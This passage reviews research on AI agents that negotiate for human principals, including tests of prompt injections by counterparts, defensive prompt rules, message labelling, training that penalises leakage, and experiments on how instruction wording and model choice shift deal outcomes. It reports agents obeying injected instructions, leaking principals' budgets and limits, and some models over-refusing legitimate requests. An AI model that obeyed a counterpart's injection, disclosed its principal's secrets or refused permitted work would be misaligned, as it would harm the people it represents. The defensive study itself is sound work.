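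Liu's 17 models, all released in 2025 or 2026, obeyed injections in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that contained one. A model counted as obeying if it disclosed the requested identity details or immediately accepted an offer that needed its principal's approval. The table shows the three families with more than one model. The numbers in the model names give their approximate size in billions of parameters.

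| Family | Negotiations in which the model obeyed the injection |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (Google) | E2B: 5%; E4B: 19%; 12B: 44%; 26B: 25%; 31B: 31% |
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | 0.8B: 15%; 2B: 28%; 4B: 39%; 9B: 57%; 27B: 35%; 35B: 51% |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 20b: 35%; 120b: 30% |

Larger models were not reliably safer. The smallest Gemma model obeyed least often, but it was a poor negotiator and got the right outcome without a breach in only 25% of all its negotiations.

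Liu also ran each situation with a cooperative counterpart as a baseline. Averaged over the models, the share of negotiations that reached the right outcome without a breach fell by 12 percentage points when the counterpart used an injection. Ordinary hard bargaining also lowered the share, by 7 points for very low opening offers and 9 for stonewalling. False deadlines and invented company rules made no significant difference.

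Some manipulation contains no instruction. *Market Signal Injection* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested agents that set prices in a simulated market by altering the number formatting, the order of competitors or the commentary around the market figures, while leaving the figures unchanged. Commentary with a positive or negative slant moved prices the most, and larger models were again not consistently more robust.

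### Whether newer models resist better

Newer models handle some kinds of deception better. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent chose between options such as routes, using reports from four sources. One source lied at a fixed rate, and the agent could detect this only by noticing contradictions. At higher rates, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell as low as 62%.

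In bargaining, the differences between recent models are smaller. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had a language model rate, from 0 to 4, how readily uninformed agents believed their counterparts. A score of 2 meant the agent weighed claims critically, and 3 meant it tended to trust them. When the counterpart knew more, all five models averaged between 2.2 and 2.7. GPT-5.5 was slightly more trusting than the older GPT-5.2.

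A newer model can also be more vulnerable to manipulation. Li and Shi quote Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, which describes the model as "more susceptible to scammers" than Opus 4.7. Anthropic had trained the older model in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, but dropped that training after finding that it contributed to dishonesty.

Strong models also still disclose secrets. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a rental negotiation in which GPT-5.5 revealed its user's budget and lease constraints. This single example doesn't show how often the model discloses such information.

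The strongest evidence of improvement is for crude injections, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted far better than GPT-4o. No published study appears to have tried the Inject+Voss message on a recent commercial model. A polite request for a list of offers looks much less suspicious than a fake emergency alert, so a model that resists the alert may not resist the request.

### Defences a principal can write

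Therapist 2.0 includes a defensive clause that bans its agent from revealing its outside option, and the agent obeyed it in the printed game. The entry also includes a warning that counterparts sometimes argue against their own interests and that the agent shouldn't fall for this.

Li and Shi wrote a more systematic set of seven rules after studying more than 50 negotiations and similar tasks in which Claude Sonnet had failed its principal. Suppose an agent is selling a car for $15,000 and its principal would accept $12,000. The main rules would apply as follows:

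- The agent treats the buyer as a stranger. It can't verify the buyer's credentials or deadlines, and nothing the buyer writes overrides the principal's briefing.
- It declines questions in general terms. "I can't discuss that" reveals less than a refusal that names the secret.
- It keeps its offers above $12,000 and never proposes that figure itself.
- If the principal has authorized a small extra concession, the agent holds it in reserve and keeps its size private.

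Li and Shi tested the rules on 36 tasks. The table shows how often selected models failed their principal. A model failed if it disclosed or conceded too much, or if it refused a legitimate request. In the last column, software also labelled each message as coming from the principal or a third party.

| Model | No rules | Rules | Rules and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 25% | 12% | 14% |
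| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 11% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet | 19% | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Opus | 11% | 19% | 19% |
| GPT-5-mini | 44% | 76% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 63% | 71% | 71% |

These figures come from single runs, and one task is worth almost 3 percentage points, so the rise for Claude Opus amounts to only three tasks. The rules clearly helped Qwen3-32B, but across the nine models with low failure rates they made no significant difference overall. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini failed mainly by refusing too much, and a warning about hostile strangers made them refuse even more. Li and Shi found the same trade-off between fewer leaks and more refusals with other methods, including training.

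An overly cautious negotiator makes fewer deals. In Liu's tests, the loyalty instructions that reduced Qwen3.5-9B's leaks also more than halved the number of deals it made. A principal with a poor outside option could lose more from such instructions than from an occasional leak.

Narrower clauses might do less harm. To guard against a trick like the one in Inject+Voss, a principal could write that the counterpart reads everything the agent sends, whatever it promises, and that the agent should make only one offer at a time. Nobody seems to have tested this. Anthropic's findings give some reason to expect a reminder to help, since its models understood that sources have their own incentives but didn't act on this unprompted.

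The safest way to protect a secret may be to leave it out of the instructions. Ethan, the man with the hospital bill, let his agent agree to $2,650 without asking him, but would pay up to $3,600 if asked. If he had given the agent only the lower figure and told it to ask about anything above that, it could not have disclosed the $3,600. The agent could still have lost him the chance to pay less than $2,650 by revealing everything it knew, and he would have had to answer more questions.

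### Defences outside the instruction

The model weighs a written clause against any injected instructions, whereas software can enforce some limits regardless of what the model concludes. Liu's program for checking binding steps blocked unauthorized deals, but preventing leaks would require a filter on outgoing text. A filter that searches for the principal's limit would catch "$3,600" but could miss "a bit above three and a half thousand".

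Message labels address the problem that the model reads everything as one text. In a separate test with 12 tasks, an agent given only Li and Shi's rules refused its principal's requests in nine because it mistook the principal for the other side. With labels, it did so in three. The improvement held even when the other side added fake labels to its messages.

Software can also clean incoming text before the model reads it. Lee and Park found that converting market data to a standard form removed the slanted commentary they tested. This works better for prices and delivery dates than for open-ended talks, where the agent needs to read what the counterpart writes.

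Most principals can't retrain the model they use, but developers can. Huang and colleagues trained small models against a language model that played the opponent. After each reply, the opponent tried to reconstruct the principal's secrets, and the trained model received a reward:

reward = usefulness − 0.5 × leakage

Usefulness measures progress on the principal's task, and leakage measures how much secret information the opponent recovered, weighting more damaging secrets more heavily. Both run from 0 to 1. A model that refuses to talk therefore scores low on usefulness, even if it leaks nothing.

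In models with 8 billion parameters, this training reduced leakage in a single reply by 31 to 44 percentage points, and the models also became more useful. In separate exercises with manipulated evidence, their decisions became up to 29 points more accurate. The opponent did not learn during training, so it never adapted to the models' defences.

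## How much does the result depend on who wrote the instruction?

When about 300 people wrote instructions for the same car sale, with the same facts, goal and model, most of the variation in how their agents split the gain came from differences between the writers. It is less clear why some writers did better than others, because the personal traits the researchers measured explained only a small part of the variation, and the experiment can't separate skill at instructing a model from effort, knowledge of bargaining or a preference for fairness.

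### The car sale

In *Agentic Interactions* (2025), Imas, Lee and Misra had each participant write two instructions, one for an agent buying a used car and one for an agent selling it. The car was a 2020 Toyota Camry in the Chicago area with 45,000 miles and no accidents. The seller could trade it in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so any deal between those prices produced a combined gain, or surplus, of $4,000.

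| Price | Seller gains | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|
| $18,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| $20,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| $20,500 | $2,500 | $1,500 |
| $22,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| No deal | $0 | $0 |

Each participant's bonus was the average surplus their agents earned as buyer and seller, divided by 1,000. Someone whose agents sold and bought at $20,500 would earn $2. Selling for $500 more and buying for $500 less would add only 50 cents.

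The researchers asked participants for a "strategic playbook" that would also work with other values and showed them examples of good and bad instructions. Participants could then simulate as many negotiations as they liked before submitting. Other people bargained over the same car directly, in real time. Each played one role and earned a bonus that depended on their own surplus.

eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* gives more of the design: 299 people in the group that used agents, 304 in the human comparison group, and up to 12 rounds per negotiation. The agents played a round robin, so each author's text faced many opponents. eLLMo sells simulated customers that it controls through written personas, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that instructions matter a great deal.

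### What the equal conditions rule out

In an ordinary car market, one seller may get a better price than another because they can wait longer or know more about the car. Imas and colleagues removed these differences. All participants had the same information and earned more by winning more surplus, and all the agents used the same model. The remaining differences in price came from the text each person wrote and the model's randomness, which produces a range of prices even when instructions are identical.

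A round robin makes it possible to separate the two. The standard method treats each result as a sum:

seller's gain = overall average + effect of the seller's author + effect of the buyer's author + remainder

An author whose agent gets high prices from nearly every buyer has a large positive effect as a seller. The remaining variation in price reflects chance and anything specific to one pairing of seller and buyer.

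Participants' goals may not have been quite as equal as they were meant to be. A participant who thinks it wrong to push the other side for more could ask for an even split, which would cost almost nothing with so little money at stake. In the Empiricrafting interview *Alex Imas*, Imas said that some people told their agents to finish at 50/50, and the agents did. Such an instruction does exactly what its author wants, even if another would have earned more.

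The two sides of every deal share $4,000, so the average agent earns $2,000 per deal, and less per negotiation when failed talks are included. An agent that closed every negotiation at an even split would therefore earn at least as much as the average.

### The spread of outcomes

Imas and colleagues found that results varied at least as much between agents as between people, although economists might expect agents with the same model and goal to reach similar prices. eLLMo reports that the variance was 16.5% higher for agents, which makes the typical distance from the average only about 8% larger.

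That difference could be partly chance. If the 304 people in the comparison group each bargained once, they produced only 152 results, and a variance estimated from so few results is typically off by about 10%. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that agents did not make outcomes uniform, but weaker evidence that they made them more unequal.

The drop in even splits is much clearer. According to eLLMo, about 35% of deals between people divided the surplus equally, compared with about 14% of deals between agents. Imas's slides show two clusters in the agents' results, one at an even split and one at zero. A zero for the seller can mean either that the talks failed or that the car sold for $18,000 and the buyer got the whole $4,000 surplus. Some of the zeros were evidently lopsided deals, since eLLMo reports that many negotiations left the seller with almost none of the surplus.

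Imas says in the interview that people's results stay close together because they follow a norm of splitting the difference, and that agents don't follow it. That can be true even though agents in the printed MIT games often proposed to meet in the middle, because the midpoint between two offers usually doesn't split the surplus evenly. If the seller is asking $21,800 and the buyer is offering $19,400, the midpoint is $20,600, which gives the seller $2,600 and the buyer $1,400. Agents could constantly propose to meet in the middle and still rarely reach the even split of $20,000, and the agent with the more extreme opening offer would benefit.

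### How much of the variation comes from the authors

Three percentages from the experiment describe the authors' influence in different ways.

| Used to predict the results | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which two people wrote the instructions | about 73% |
| The text of the instructions, converted to embeddings | about 63% |
| The authors' measured characteristics | 16.9% |

Bronevetsky (2026) gives the 73% in *Agentic Interactions*, a summary of a talk by Imas. eLLMo describes it as a share of the variation in how agents divided the surplus. Imas's slides give the other two figures without specifying what they are shares of. The author influences the agent only through the text, so the three figures overlap, and adding them would count the same influence more than once.

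The 73% also combines the influence of two people, the one who wrote the buyer's instruction and the one who wrote the seller's. If both mattered equally, each person's instruction would account for about 36% of the variation.

Each participant wrote only one instruction per role, so the effect of the author can't be separated from the effect of that particular text. Someone who had a bad day and wrote a poor instruction for the seller would look like a poor author. Having the same people write instructions for several products would show how much of the effect comes from the person. It would be quicker to check whether the people who wrote the best instructions for the seller also wrote the best ones for the buyer.

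An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds long, that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. With only about 300 authors, a formula that used all those numbers could fit the existing results closely and still fail on a new instruction. The 63% is therefore a good guide to new instructions only if the researchers tested the formula on authors they had left out when fitting it.

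Imas and colleagues use Misra's theory of "foundation priors" to explain why the result depends on who wrote the instruction. Under this theory, the model responds to everything in a prompt, including wording unrelated to the goal. Two people may give an agent the same $10,000 budget for a car, but the rest of their wording can lead the model to adopt different personas and so reach different prices.

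The results fit this theory, but they also fit a simpler explanation. One author may have told the seller's agent to open at $21,900 and another at $20,500, in which case the agents got different prices because they were told to ask for different amounts. To test the theory, researchers could have several people rewrite the same instruction in their own style, keeping every tactic and number.

### Luck in the MIT competition

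The MIT results suggest that authors have far less influence on any single negotiation. In the chair sale, where price was also the only issue, the entries' average scores had a standard deviation of $4.59. Single results had a standard deviation of at least $19, because about a third of the talks failed and scored zero. Differences between entries therefore account for at most about 6% of the variance in single results (4.59² ÷ 19²).

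Part of the gap between 6% and 73% comes from what the two figures measure. The MIT averages combine both roles, so an entry that was good at selling and bad at buying looks average, and they exclude the influence of whoever wrote the counterpart's instruction. If the 73% covers only how agents split the surplus in completed deals, it also excludes the luck involved in whether they reached a deal. In the Camry negotiations, people could also write separate instructions for each role and include prices, which probably made their agents' behavior more distinctive.

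For someone selling one chair, luck may therefore matter more than good wording. For a company that runs thousands of negotiations, luck would average out, but the effect of its instruction would remain.

### Which traits predicted results

Imas and colleagues collected information on participants' demographics, personality, attitudes to risk and delay, behavior in economic games, reasoning style and negotiation experience. Bronevetsky lists demographics, behavior in the games and negotiation experience as the strongest predictors. If the 16.9% and the 73% are shares of the same total, the measured traits account for just under a quarter of the instruction writers' combined influence.

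Some of that may also be chance. With 299 people, even 20 traits unrelated to bargaining would be expected to explain about 7% of the differences between authors. The traits are therefore a poor basis for deciding whose instructions to trust.

According to eLLMo, women who sold the car in person did worse than men, but agents selling with instructions from women did better than agents selling with instructions from men. The agents had no information about who wrote the instructions, so the gap must have come from the instructions themselves and not from prejudice in the counterpart's agent.

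That still leaves several possible causes. The women may have asked for a different tone, written more detailed instructions or run more practice negotiations. In the MIT competition, negotiators with warm instructions closed more deals, so a difference in warmth could explain the gender gap, but nobody appears to have checked. The comparison is also weak evidence for a general reversal, because it uses two separate groups of about 300 people who may have differed in other ways.

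The link with negotiation experience has the same weakness. Experienced negotiators may write better instructions because of what they know about bargaining, or because they are older, better educated or more interested in the task. To find out whether the knowledge itself helps, researchers would have to train randomly chosen participants in negotiation and compare their instructions with those of the other participants.

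Vaccaro and colleagues left entrants' experience out of their regressions for the MIT competition, so the results don't show whether a negotiation teacher or a programmer would write the better instruction.

### Machine fluency

The abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (December 2025), defines machine fluency as the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues one's own objective. Fluency can be measured here because everyone had the same goal, to win as much surplus as possible. An author whose agents win more surplus from the same opponents has, on this measure, instructed them better. If one author's agents average $2,300 and another's average $1,700, the difference in fluency is worth $600 per negotiation.

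eLLMo describes machine fluency differently, as the 83% of the variation that measured traits leave unexplained. That can't be right if 73% is the authors' entire share of the same variation, because the other 27% is chance or depends on the particular pairing. At most, about 56% would be both tied to the authors and unexplained by their traits. The abstract also reports that people's characteristics predict their fluency, which would make no sense if fluency were only what those characteristics fail to explain. It is simpler to treat an author's whole effect on the surplus as fluency, with traits predicting a small part of it.

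Even so, the measure combines several things, including skill at instructing a model and skill at negotiating. Someone who is fluent in the ordinary sense, meaning excellent at getting a model to follow orders, would still score low if they ordered it to open at a terrible price. Having the same people bargain in person and write instructions would help separate the two skills, but in this experiment separate groups did the two tasks.

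The result also depends on effort. Participants could test their instructions as many times as they wanted, but the bonus gave them little reason to continue for long. Some of the best authors may have done well just because they kept testing longer.

eLLMo reports that participants instructed buyers' agents more effectively than sellers' agents, and interprets this as evidence that fluency depends on the task. But because each side's gain is the other's loss, buyers would also come out ahead if the model itself were better at buying than selling. Models do differ in how well they play each role. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, is weak as a buyer.

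### Specification hazard

Imas and colleagues compare an instruction to a contract. In economics, contracts are incomplete because a principal who hires someone can't cover every situation in writing. The usual worry is moral hazard, meaning the person may slack off when the principal isn't looking, and the usual remedy is pay tied to results.

Suppose the Camry's owner hires a salesperson for 10% of everything above $18,000 and says only to open at $21,500 and be firm. A buyer then makes a final offer of $20,500. The owner's instructions don't cover final offers, but the salesperson can use the commission to decide, since accepting earns $250 and refusing earns nothing.

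A language model earns no commission, and in situations its instruction doesn't cover, its behavior depends on its training, which the principal can't inspect. It might refuse the $20,500 because the owner asked it to be firm, or give way earlier because its training favored agreeable replies. Imas and colleagues use the term "specification hazard" for the risk that an agent won't serve the principal where the instruction is incomplete. eLLMo gives the example of a seller's agent told to "get the best deal possible", which might interpret this as avoiding conflict or closing in as few rounds as possible.

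Bronevetsky notes that principals can learn what an AI agent pursues by experimenting with it. The Camry's owner could run the final-offer situation 50 times before the sale, which would be impossible with a human salesperson, and add a rule if the agent kept refusing.

The Camry results don't show how much damage specification hazard does, because a low surplus could mean either that the agent departed from what its author wanted or that it faithfully carried out a bad plan. Telling these apart would require comparing each agent's moves with its instruction and, in situations the instruction didn't cover, with what the author would have wanted.

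### Whether better instructions can be taught or copied

Imas and colleagues suggest that machine fluency could become a new source of inequality, with people who have it getting better deals than those who don't. How serious this becomes depends partly on how easily people can learn the skill.

Everyone in the experiment saw examples of good and bad instructions before writing their own. According to Bronevetsky, the bad examples set strict boundaries such as a minimum or maximum price, while the good ones described a strategy and overall goals in detail. The examples may have made the instructions more alike, in which case authors who hadn't seen them would differ even more. They may also have given an advantage to people who read them carefully and imitated them. Since there was no group without examples, the experiment can't show whether they improved anyone's results.

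The advice in the examples is also debatable. A fixed minimum of $20,000 would lose a profitable sale at $19,500, but a minimum of $18,000 would block only sales made at a loss. Participants who took the examples to mean that all price limits are bad may have left out a useful safeguard.

An instruction is also much easier to pass on than most skills. A poor negotiator can paste in a colleague's prompt, and one good author could write for thousands of people. AI can help write instructions too, as it did in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment.

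In the interview, the host Andrey Fradkin argued that personal assistants will delegate bargaining to specialist agents, so the details of a customer's instructions will matter less. Imas agreed that designers could avoid much of the problem this way, and described the experiment as an "existence proof" that authors' wording can make results vary more, not as a forecast of the size of that effect in real markets.

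In real markets, principals also want different things, which could make results vary more than they did in the experiment. Their instructions may also differ from how they would behave themselves. Imas described an ongoing study in which people first reveal their preferences and then program an agent to make the same kinds of choices. They tend to give it the preferences they wish they had, such as more patience. A seller who admires toughness might tell an agent to hold firm in situations where the seller would give in.

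Principals may also step in during the talks, which the instruction writers in the Camry negotiations could not do. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people traded chips in groups of three with optional AI help. They used it to make offers 55% of the time when the AI advised them, 43% when it coached them on their own drafts, and 49% when they could delegate the offer to it. They followed its advice even less often when deciding whether to accept an offer. The result then depends on the principal's judgement during the negotiation as well as on what they wrote beforehand.

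Nobody appears to have replicated the Camry experiment. Anthropic reran its book-trading markets dozens of times with different instructions, but its own researchers wrote them, so the reruns don't measure how much results depend on the people writing them. A replication would be most useful if each person wrote instructions for several different deals and was paid enough to make careful work worthwhile.

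## Does the wording still matter when the model is stronger?

In two market experiments by Anthropic, the choice of model affected people's results more than their instructions did. But the clearest null result concerns bargaining style, and other parts of a principal's instructions can still matter a great deal. In a comparison by Liang and Xu, a single number in the prompt, which set how patient the agent should be, changed the split of the gains more than anything else did.

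### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that the company ran for 69 of its San Francisco employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The researchers used the answers to write a system prompt for each agent and gave everyone a $100 budget. The agents posted listings and haggled on Slack without consulting the employees.

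Four copies of the market ran at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. Only the deals in one all-Opus market were real, and the employees didn't learn which market it was until they had filled in a survey. The agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

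Each participant's goods and instructions stayed the same in all four markets, so the researchers could compare how the same person did with each model. Opus closed about two more deals per person than Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so these are differences of 12% to 13%.

The same lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with an Opus agent and $35 with a Haiku agent. The Opus agent opened at $60, and several interested buyers bid the price up. The Haiku agent opened at $40 and then lowered its price. The owner had given both agents the same instructions, so the opening price depended partly on the model.

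The price estimates cover only completed sales. Anthropic acknowledges that if Opus was better at finding good opportunities, some of its advantage came from searching rather than haggling.

Earlier research on simulated consumer sales also found that stronger agents do better. According to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), buyers with the weaker agent paid about 2% more than when both agents were equally capable, and sellers with the weaker agent lost up to 14% of their profit. The two figures are closer than they look because profit is only part of the price. If a seller buys something for $80 and sells it for $100, a price cut of $2.80, or 2.8%, removes 14% of the profit.

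The participants in Project Deal hardly noticed the difference between the stronger and weaker models. Twenty-eight of them had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. They ranked their results without knowing that the models differed, and 17 preferred the Opus results while 11 preferred the Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. They also rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Someone represented by a weak model may therefore not realize that a stronger one would have done better.

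### Aggressive instructions

Some participants wanted a tough agent, including one who asked it to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Another wanted to come across to colleagues as nice. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify everyone who had asked for aggressive bargaining, then compared their results with those of the other participants.

Aggressive sellers' goods sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also named asking prices that were about $26 higher on average. After the researchers adjusted for this, the premium fell to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less than other buyers.

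An asking price is also an instruction, and telling an agent to ask for $80 instead of $50 is more specific than telling it to be tough. When the researchers adjusted for asking prices, they removed part of what these sellers had told their agents, so the null result applies only to the style of the instructions.

The aggressive sellers may have earned $6 more because they had more valuable things to sell, rather than because they asked for $26 more. The researchers could compare models by following the same item from one market to another, but they couldn't compare instructions this way because nobody's instructions changed between markets.

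The estimates for style are also imprecise. The last column of the table shows an approximate 95% confidence interval for each effect, calculated from the p-values that Anthropic reports.

| Comparison | Estimated effect | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Opus seller, price received | +$2.68 | +$0.30 to +$5.10 |
| Aggressive seller, price received after adjustment | +$0.95 | −$0.80 to +$2.70 |
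| Opus buyer, price paid | −$2.45 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |
| Aggressive buyer, price paid | +$0.56 | −$3.30 to +$4.50 |
| Opus seller, chance that an item sells | +6.6 points | −0.2 to +13.5 points |
| Aggressive seller, chance that an item sells | +5.2 points | −7.7 to +18.1 points |

An aggressive style could have saved buyers as much as a better model did, or cost them even more, and the experiment would probably have missed it. The adjusted figure for sellers needs extra caution because Anthropic describes the underlying regression as measuring the fraction of the gap between the asking and minimum prices that the agent captured, but reports the result in dollars.

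### Project Swap

Anthropic designed Project Swap, its book exchange, as a more controlled sequel. After the employees' agents had traded, the researchers reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. They again found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

The reruns address two weaknesses of Project Deal. Repeating a market many times averages out much of the luck, and the researchers could change the instructions while keeping the same people and books. This makes the result harder to dismiss as noise. But the result only ranks two influences, and the weaker one may still be useful.

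The agents' rankings of books matched their owners' on only 61% of pairs, and a stronger negotiator can't make up for pursuing the wrong book. Similarly, one agent in Project Deal bought its owner a snowboard identical to one the owner already had, which one more sentence in the interview would have prevented.

### Five models with the same prompt

Giving different models the same advice also shows the model's influence. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Dirk Bergemann, Soheil Ghili and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3. Every model bargained with every other and with itself, as buyer and as seller. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 products, for 15,000 negotiations in total. For 200 of the products, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so the right result was no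 deal.

All five models received the same system prompt template, which included expert advice to open aggressively, use precise numbers and make smaller concessions as the talks went on. They still bargained differently. Bergemann and colleagues measured this with two ratios, given here for a seller:

- Opening aggressiveness = first asking price ÷ seller's minimum
- Concession rate = price cut ÷ (current price − seller's minimum)

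A seller with a minimum of $100 who asks for $180 has an opening ratio of 1.8. Cutting the price to $160 gives up $20 of the $80 above the minimum, a concession rate of 25%. At the same rate, the next cut would be $15, so the steps get smaller as the price approaches the minimum.

The most successful model opened far above its minimum as a seller and then conceded enough to close. It got the largest share of the gains and closed the most deals. A model that conceded quickly got the smallest share of the gains as a buyer and closed the fewest deals in that role.

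"Aggressive" here describes the agents' prices, not their manners, so this finding is compatible with the success of warm agents in the MIT competition. The link between aggressive opening prices and good results is weaker evidence than 15,000 negotiations might suggest, because there were only five models and they differed in many ways besides their opening offers. To test the effect of the opening offer, the researchers would have to make the same model start from different prices.

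The best models took a similar share of the gains on cheap and expensive items. Weaker models did well only on expensive items, where the two sides' limits were usually further apart and a clumsy strategy could still lead to a good deal. A principal with little room to bargain may therefore gain the most from a better model.

Further training can also change how an agent bargains, even when the principal's instructions stay the same. Bergemann and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on examples of negotiations. The models roughly doubled their share of the gains but reached fewer deals. In a second stage, the models practiced against a fixed opponent and were rewarded for their results. They recovered many of the lost deals but gave up some of the improvement in terms.

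The models in the tournament responded to the same advice in very different ways. Because the advice never varied, the tournament can't show how much a different prompt would have changed the results.

### Patience as an instruction

Liang and Xu varied the models and some of the settings that a principal controls. They ran 9,840 supply-contract negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and compared the results with a game-theoretic equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given what it knows and how the other side will respond.

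The agents took an average of 2.98 rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium, and lost 21% to 34% of the possible value to the delay. Stronger models did make better and safer deals. Ignoring delay, the weakest group of models achieved 91.0% of the possible value and the strongest 98.9%. In 19.2% of negotiations, the weakest group accepted contracts that would lose one side money, while the strongest group never did.

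How the two sides split the value depended mostly on how patient their prompts told them to be. In these games, patience is measured by the discount factor, δ. With a δ of 0.9, a deal is worth 90% as much after each extra round. A side that loses less from waiting can hold out for more.

Ariel Rubinstein worked out the effect in 1982 for a simpler game in which both sides know everything and take turns making offers. The side that makes the first offer gets:

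first proposer's share = (1 − δ of the other side) ÷ (1 − δ of the proposer × δ of the other side)

If both sides have a δ of 0.9, the proposer gets 0.1 ÷ 0.19, or about 53%. If the proposer's δ is 0.95 and the other side's is still 0.9, the proposer gets 0.1 ÷ 0.145, or about 69%.

A human negotiator in a hurry may find it hard to act patient. But a principal who really loses 10% of the value each round can write 0.95 into the agent's prompt, as if the loss were only 5%. Liang and Xu call the real loss from waiting "economic patience" and the number in the prompt "strategic patience".

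Exaggerating can leave the principal worse off, because the principal still loses value at the real rate. Suppose the higher number wins 69% of the value but delays agreement from the first round to the fourth. Three rounds of delay at 0.9 leave 73% of the value, and 69% of that is about 50%, slightly less than the 53% the principal would have had immediately. Liang and Xu found that the best setting depends on the role and the model, so no single number is right for every principal.

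Patience accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the study's factors could explain. Model capability, the buyer's level of demand and which side proposed first together accounted for the other 10%. These shares come from a Shapley decomposition, which averages how much each factor adds to the explanation over every order in which the factors can be added.

The 90% figure depends on how widely Liang and Xu varied each factor, and their list of factors omits the company that made the model, which also had a large effect. When models from the same company negotiated with one another, the buyer got an average of 70% of the value with Alibaba's models, 50% with Google's and 40% with OpenAI's.

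The prompts also told both agents how patient each side was. In a real negotiation, the counterpart would have to infer the agent's patience from its behavior, so a principal who writes a higher patience number into the prompt might gain less than in the experiment.

The words that agents exchange also affected the split. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share in negotiations between two GPT-5-mini agents rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. With some of Google's models, removing the text shifted the split toward sellers instead. Talk therefore influences recent models too, but an instruction about how to talk may help with one model and hurt with another.

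Their results also limit what Project Deal implies about buying a stronger model. Project Deal compared Opus and Haiku, which come from the same company. The weaker model also did worse among OpenAI's models. Replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini as the buyer, against the same seller, lowered the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2%. The pattern did not hold across companies. Among the three companies' top models, Alibaba's got the worst results when selling to the others.

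### Better models in the Camry sale

In slides on the Camry experiment, Imas writes that better models make "not much of a difference" to the results. He gives no figures or model names, so it isn't clear which results stayed the same.

If he upgraded the agents on both sides, the finding is compatible with Project Deal. The buyer and seller in the Camry sale divide a fixed sum, so better models can raise the average result only by closing more deals. A principal gains mainly by having a better model than the counterpart. In Project Deal, Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, although these averages cover different goods.

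Imas may instead have meant that the gaps between authors stayed about as wide with better models. This reading fits the slides better, because most of the preceding ones are about what explains the gaps. It also fits the claim in the abstract of *Agentic Interactions* that the person who designs an agent matters as much as, and often more than, "shared information or code". On this reading, a stronger model does not make up for a weak instruction when the other side has the same model. That is compatible with Project Deal, where the advantage came from unequal models.

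### Why wording mattered more in other experiments

Project Deal's small sample explains much of the difference between its results and those of the MIT competition. Each MIT entry played 392 negotiations per case. The 69 agents in Project Deal completed 782 deals over the four markets, or about 11 sales and 11 purchases each, and the goods ranged from ping-pong balls to a snowboard. In the MIT chair sale, an extra 50 points of dominance improved the price of a completed deal by $4, which is 5% of a mid-range price of $80. On a $20 item, 5% is $1, which is about the premium Anthropic estimated for aggressive sellers and is too small for an experiment of this size to detect.

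Project Swap was rerun dozens of times, so small numbers are a less likely explanation there. The range of instructions may matter more. Vaccaro and colleagues' entries ranged from a one-line order to negotiate badly to NegoMate's nine-section analysis. In Project Deal, Claude gave everyone the same kind of interview, and the researchers built every system prompt from the answers. This probably removed some of the differences in clarity and completeness that people's own prompts would have had. Anthropic then reduced the remaining differences to a yes-or-no label, which grouped people who asked for a friendly agent with people who expressed no preference.

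Anthropic chose its strongest and smallest models, so the gap between them was wide by comparison. Two models of similar quality might have differed less than two well-chosen instructions. Any claim that the model matters more than the wording therefore applies only to the models and instructions tested.

The MIT organizers also made wording matter much more by their choice of model and by adding a preface that told it to forget what it knew about negotiation. The agents in Project Deal, by contrast, could use Claude's own way of bargaining wherever their instructions were vague.

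The preface can't be the whole explanation if the Camry experiment didn't use one, and Imas's slides don't mention one. But the playbooks that the experiment's participants wrote may have had a similar effect, since a detailed plan leaves the model fewer decisions.

Claude's training may also have weakened harsh instructions. Developers train models to be considerate, so an agent might turn an order to lowball into a polite request for a small discount. Anthropic doubts that its agents were bad at following instructions. It points to an employee, Rowan, who asked for an agent that talked like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck". The agent stayed in character throughout.

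Rowan's cowboy shows that Claude will adopt a strange voice, but a harmless voice is a poor test of whether it will bargain ruthlessly. In one all-Opus market, the cowboy offered $55 for a folding bike after the seller's agent asked for $75, and they agreed on the midpoint, $65. In a mixed market, the same seller's agent ran on Haiku and sold the bike to the same buyer for $38, which was $27 less, even though the cowboy instruction hadn't changed.

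A better test would compare the opening offers of aggressive agents with those of other agents for similar goods. If the offers were the same, Claude probably softened the instruction. If the aggressive agents opened lower but paid just as much, Claude followed the instruction and the tactic failed. Anthropic's main account doesn't report this comparison, so Claude may have resisted harsh instructions, but this is unproven.

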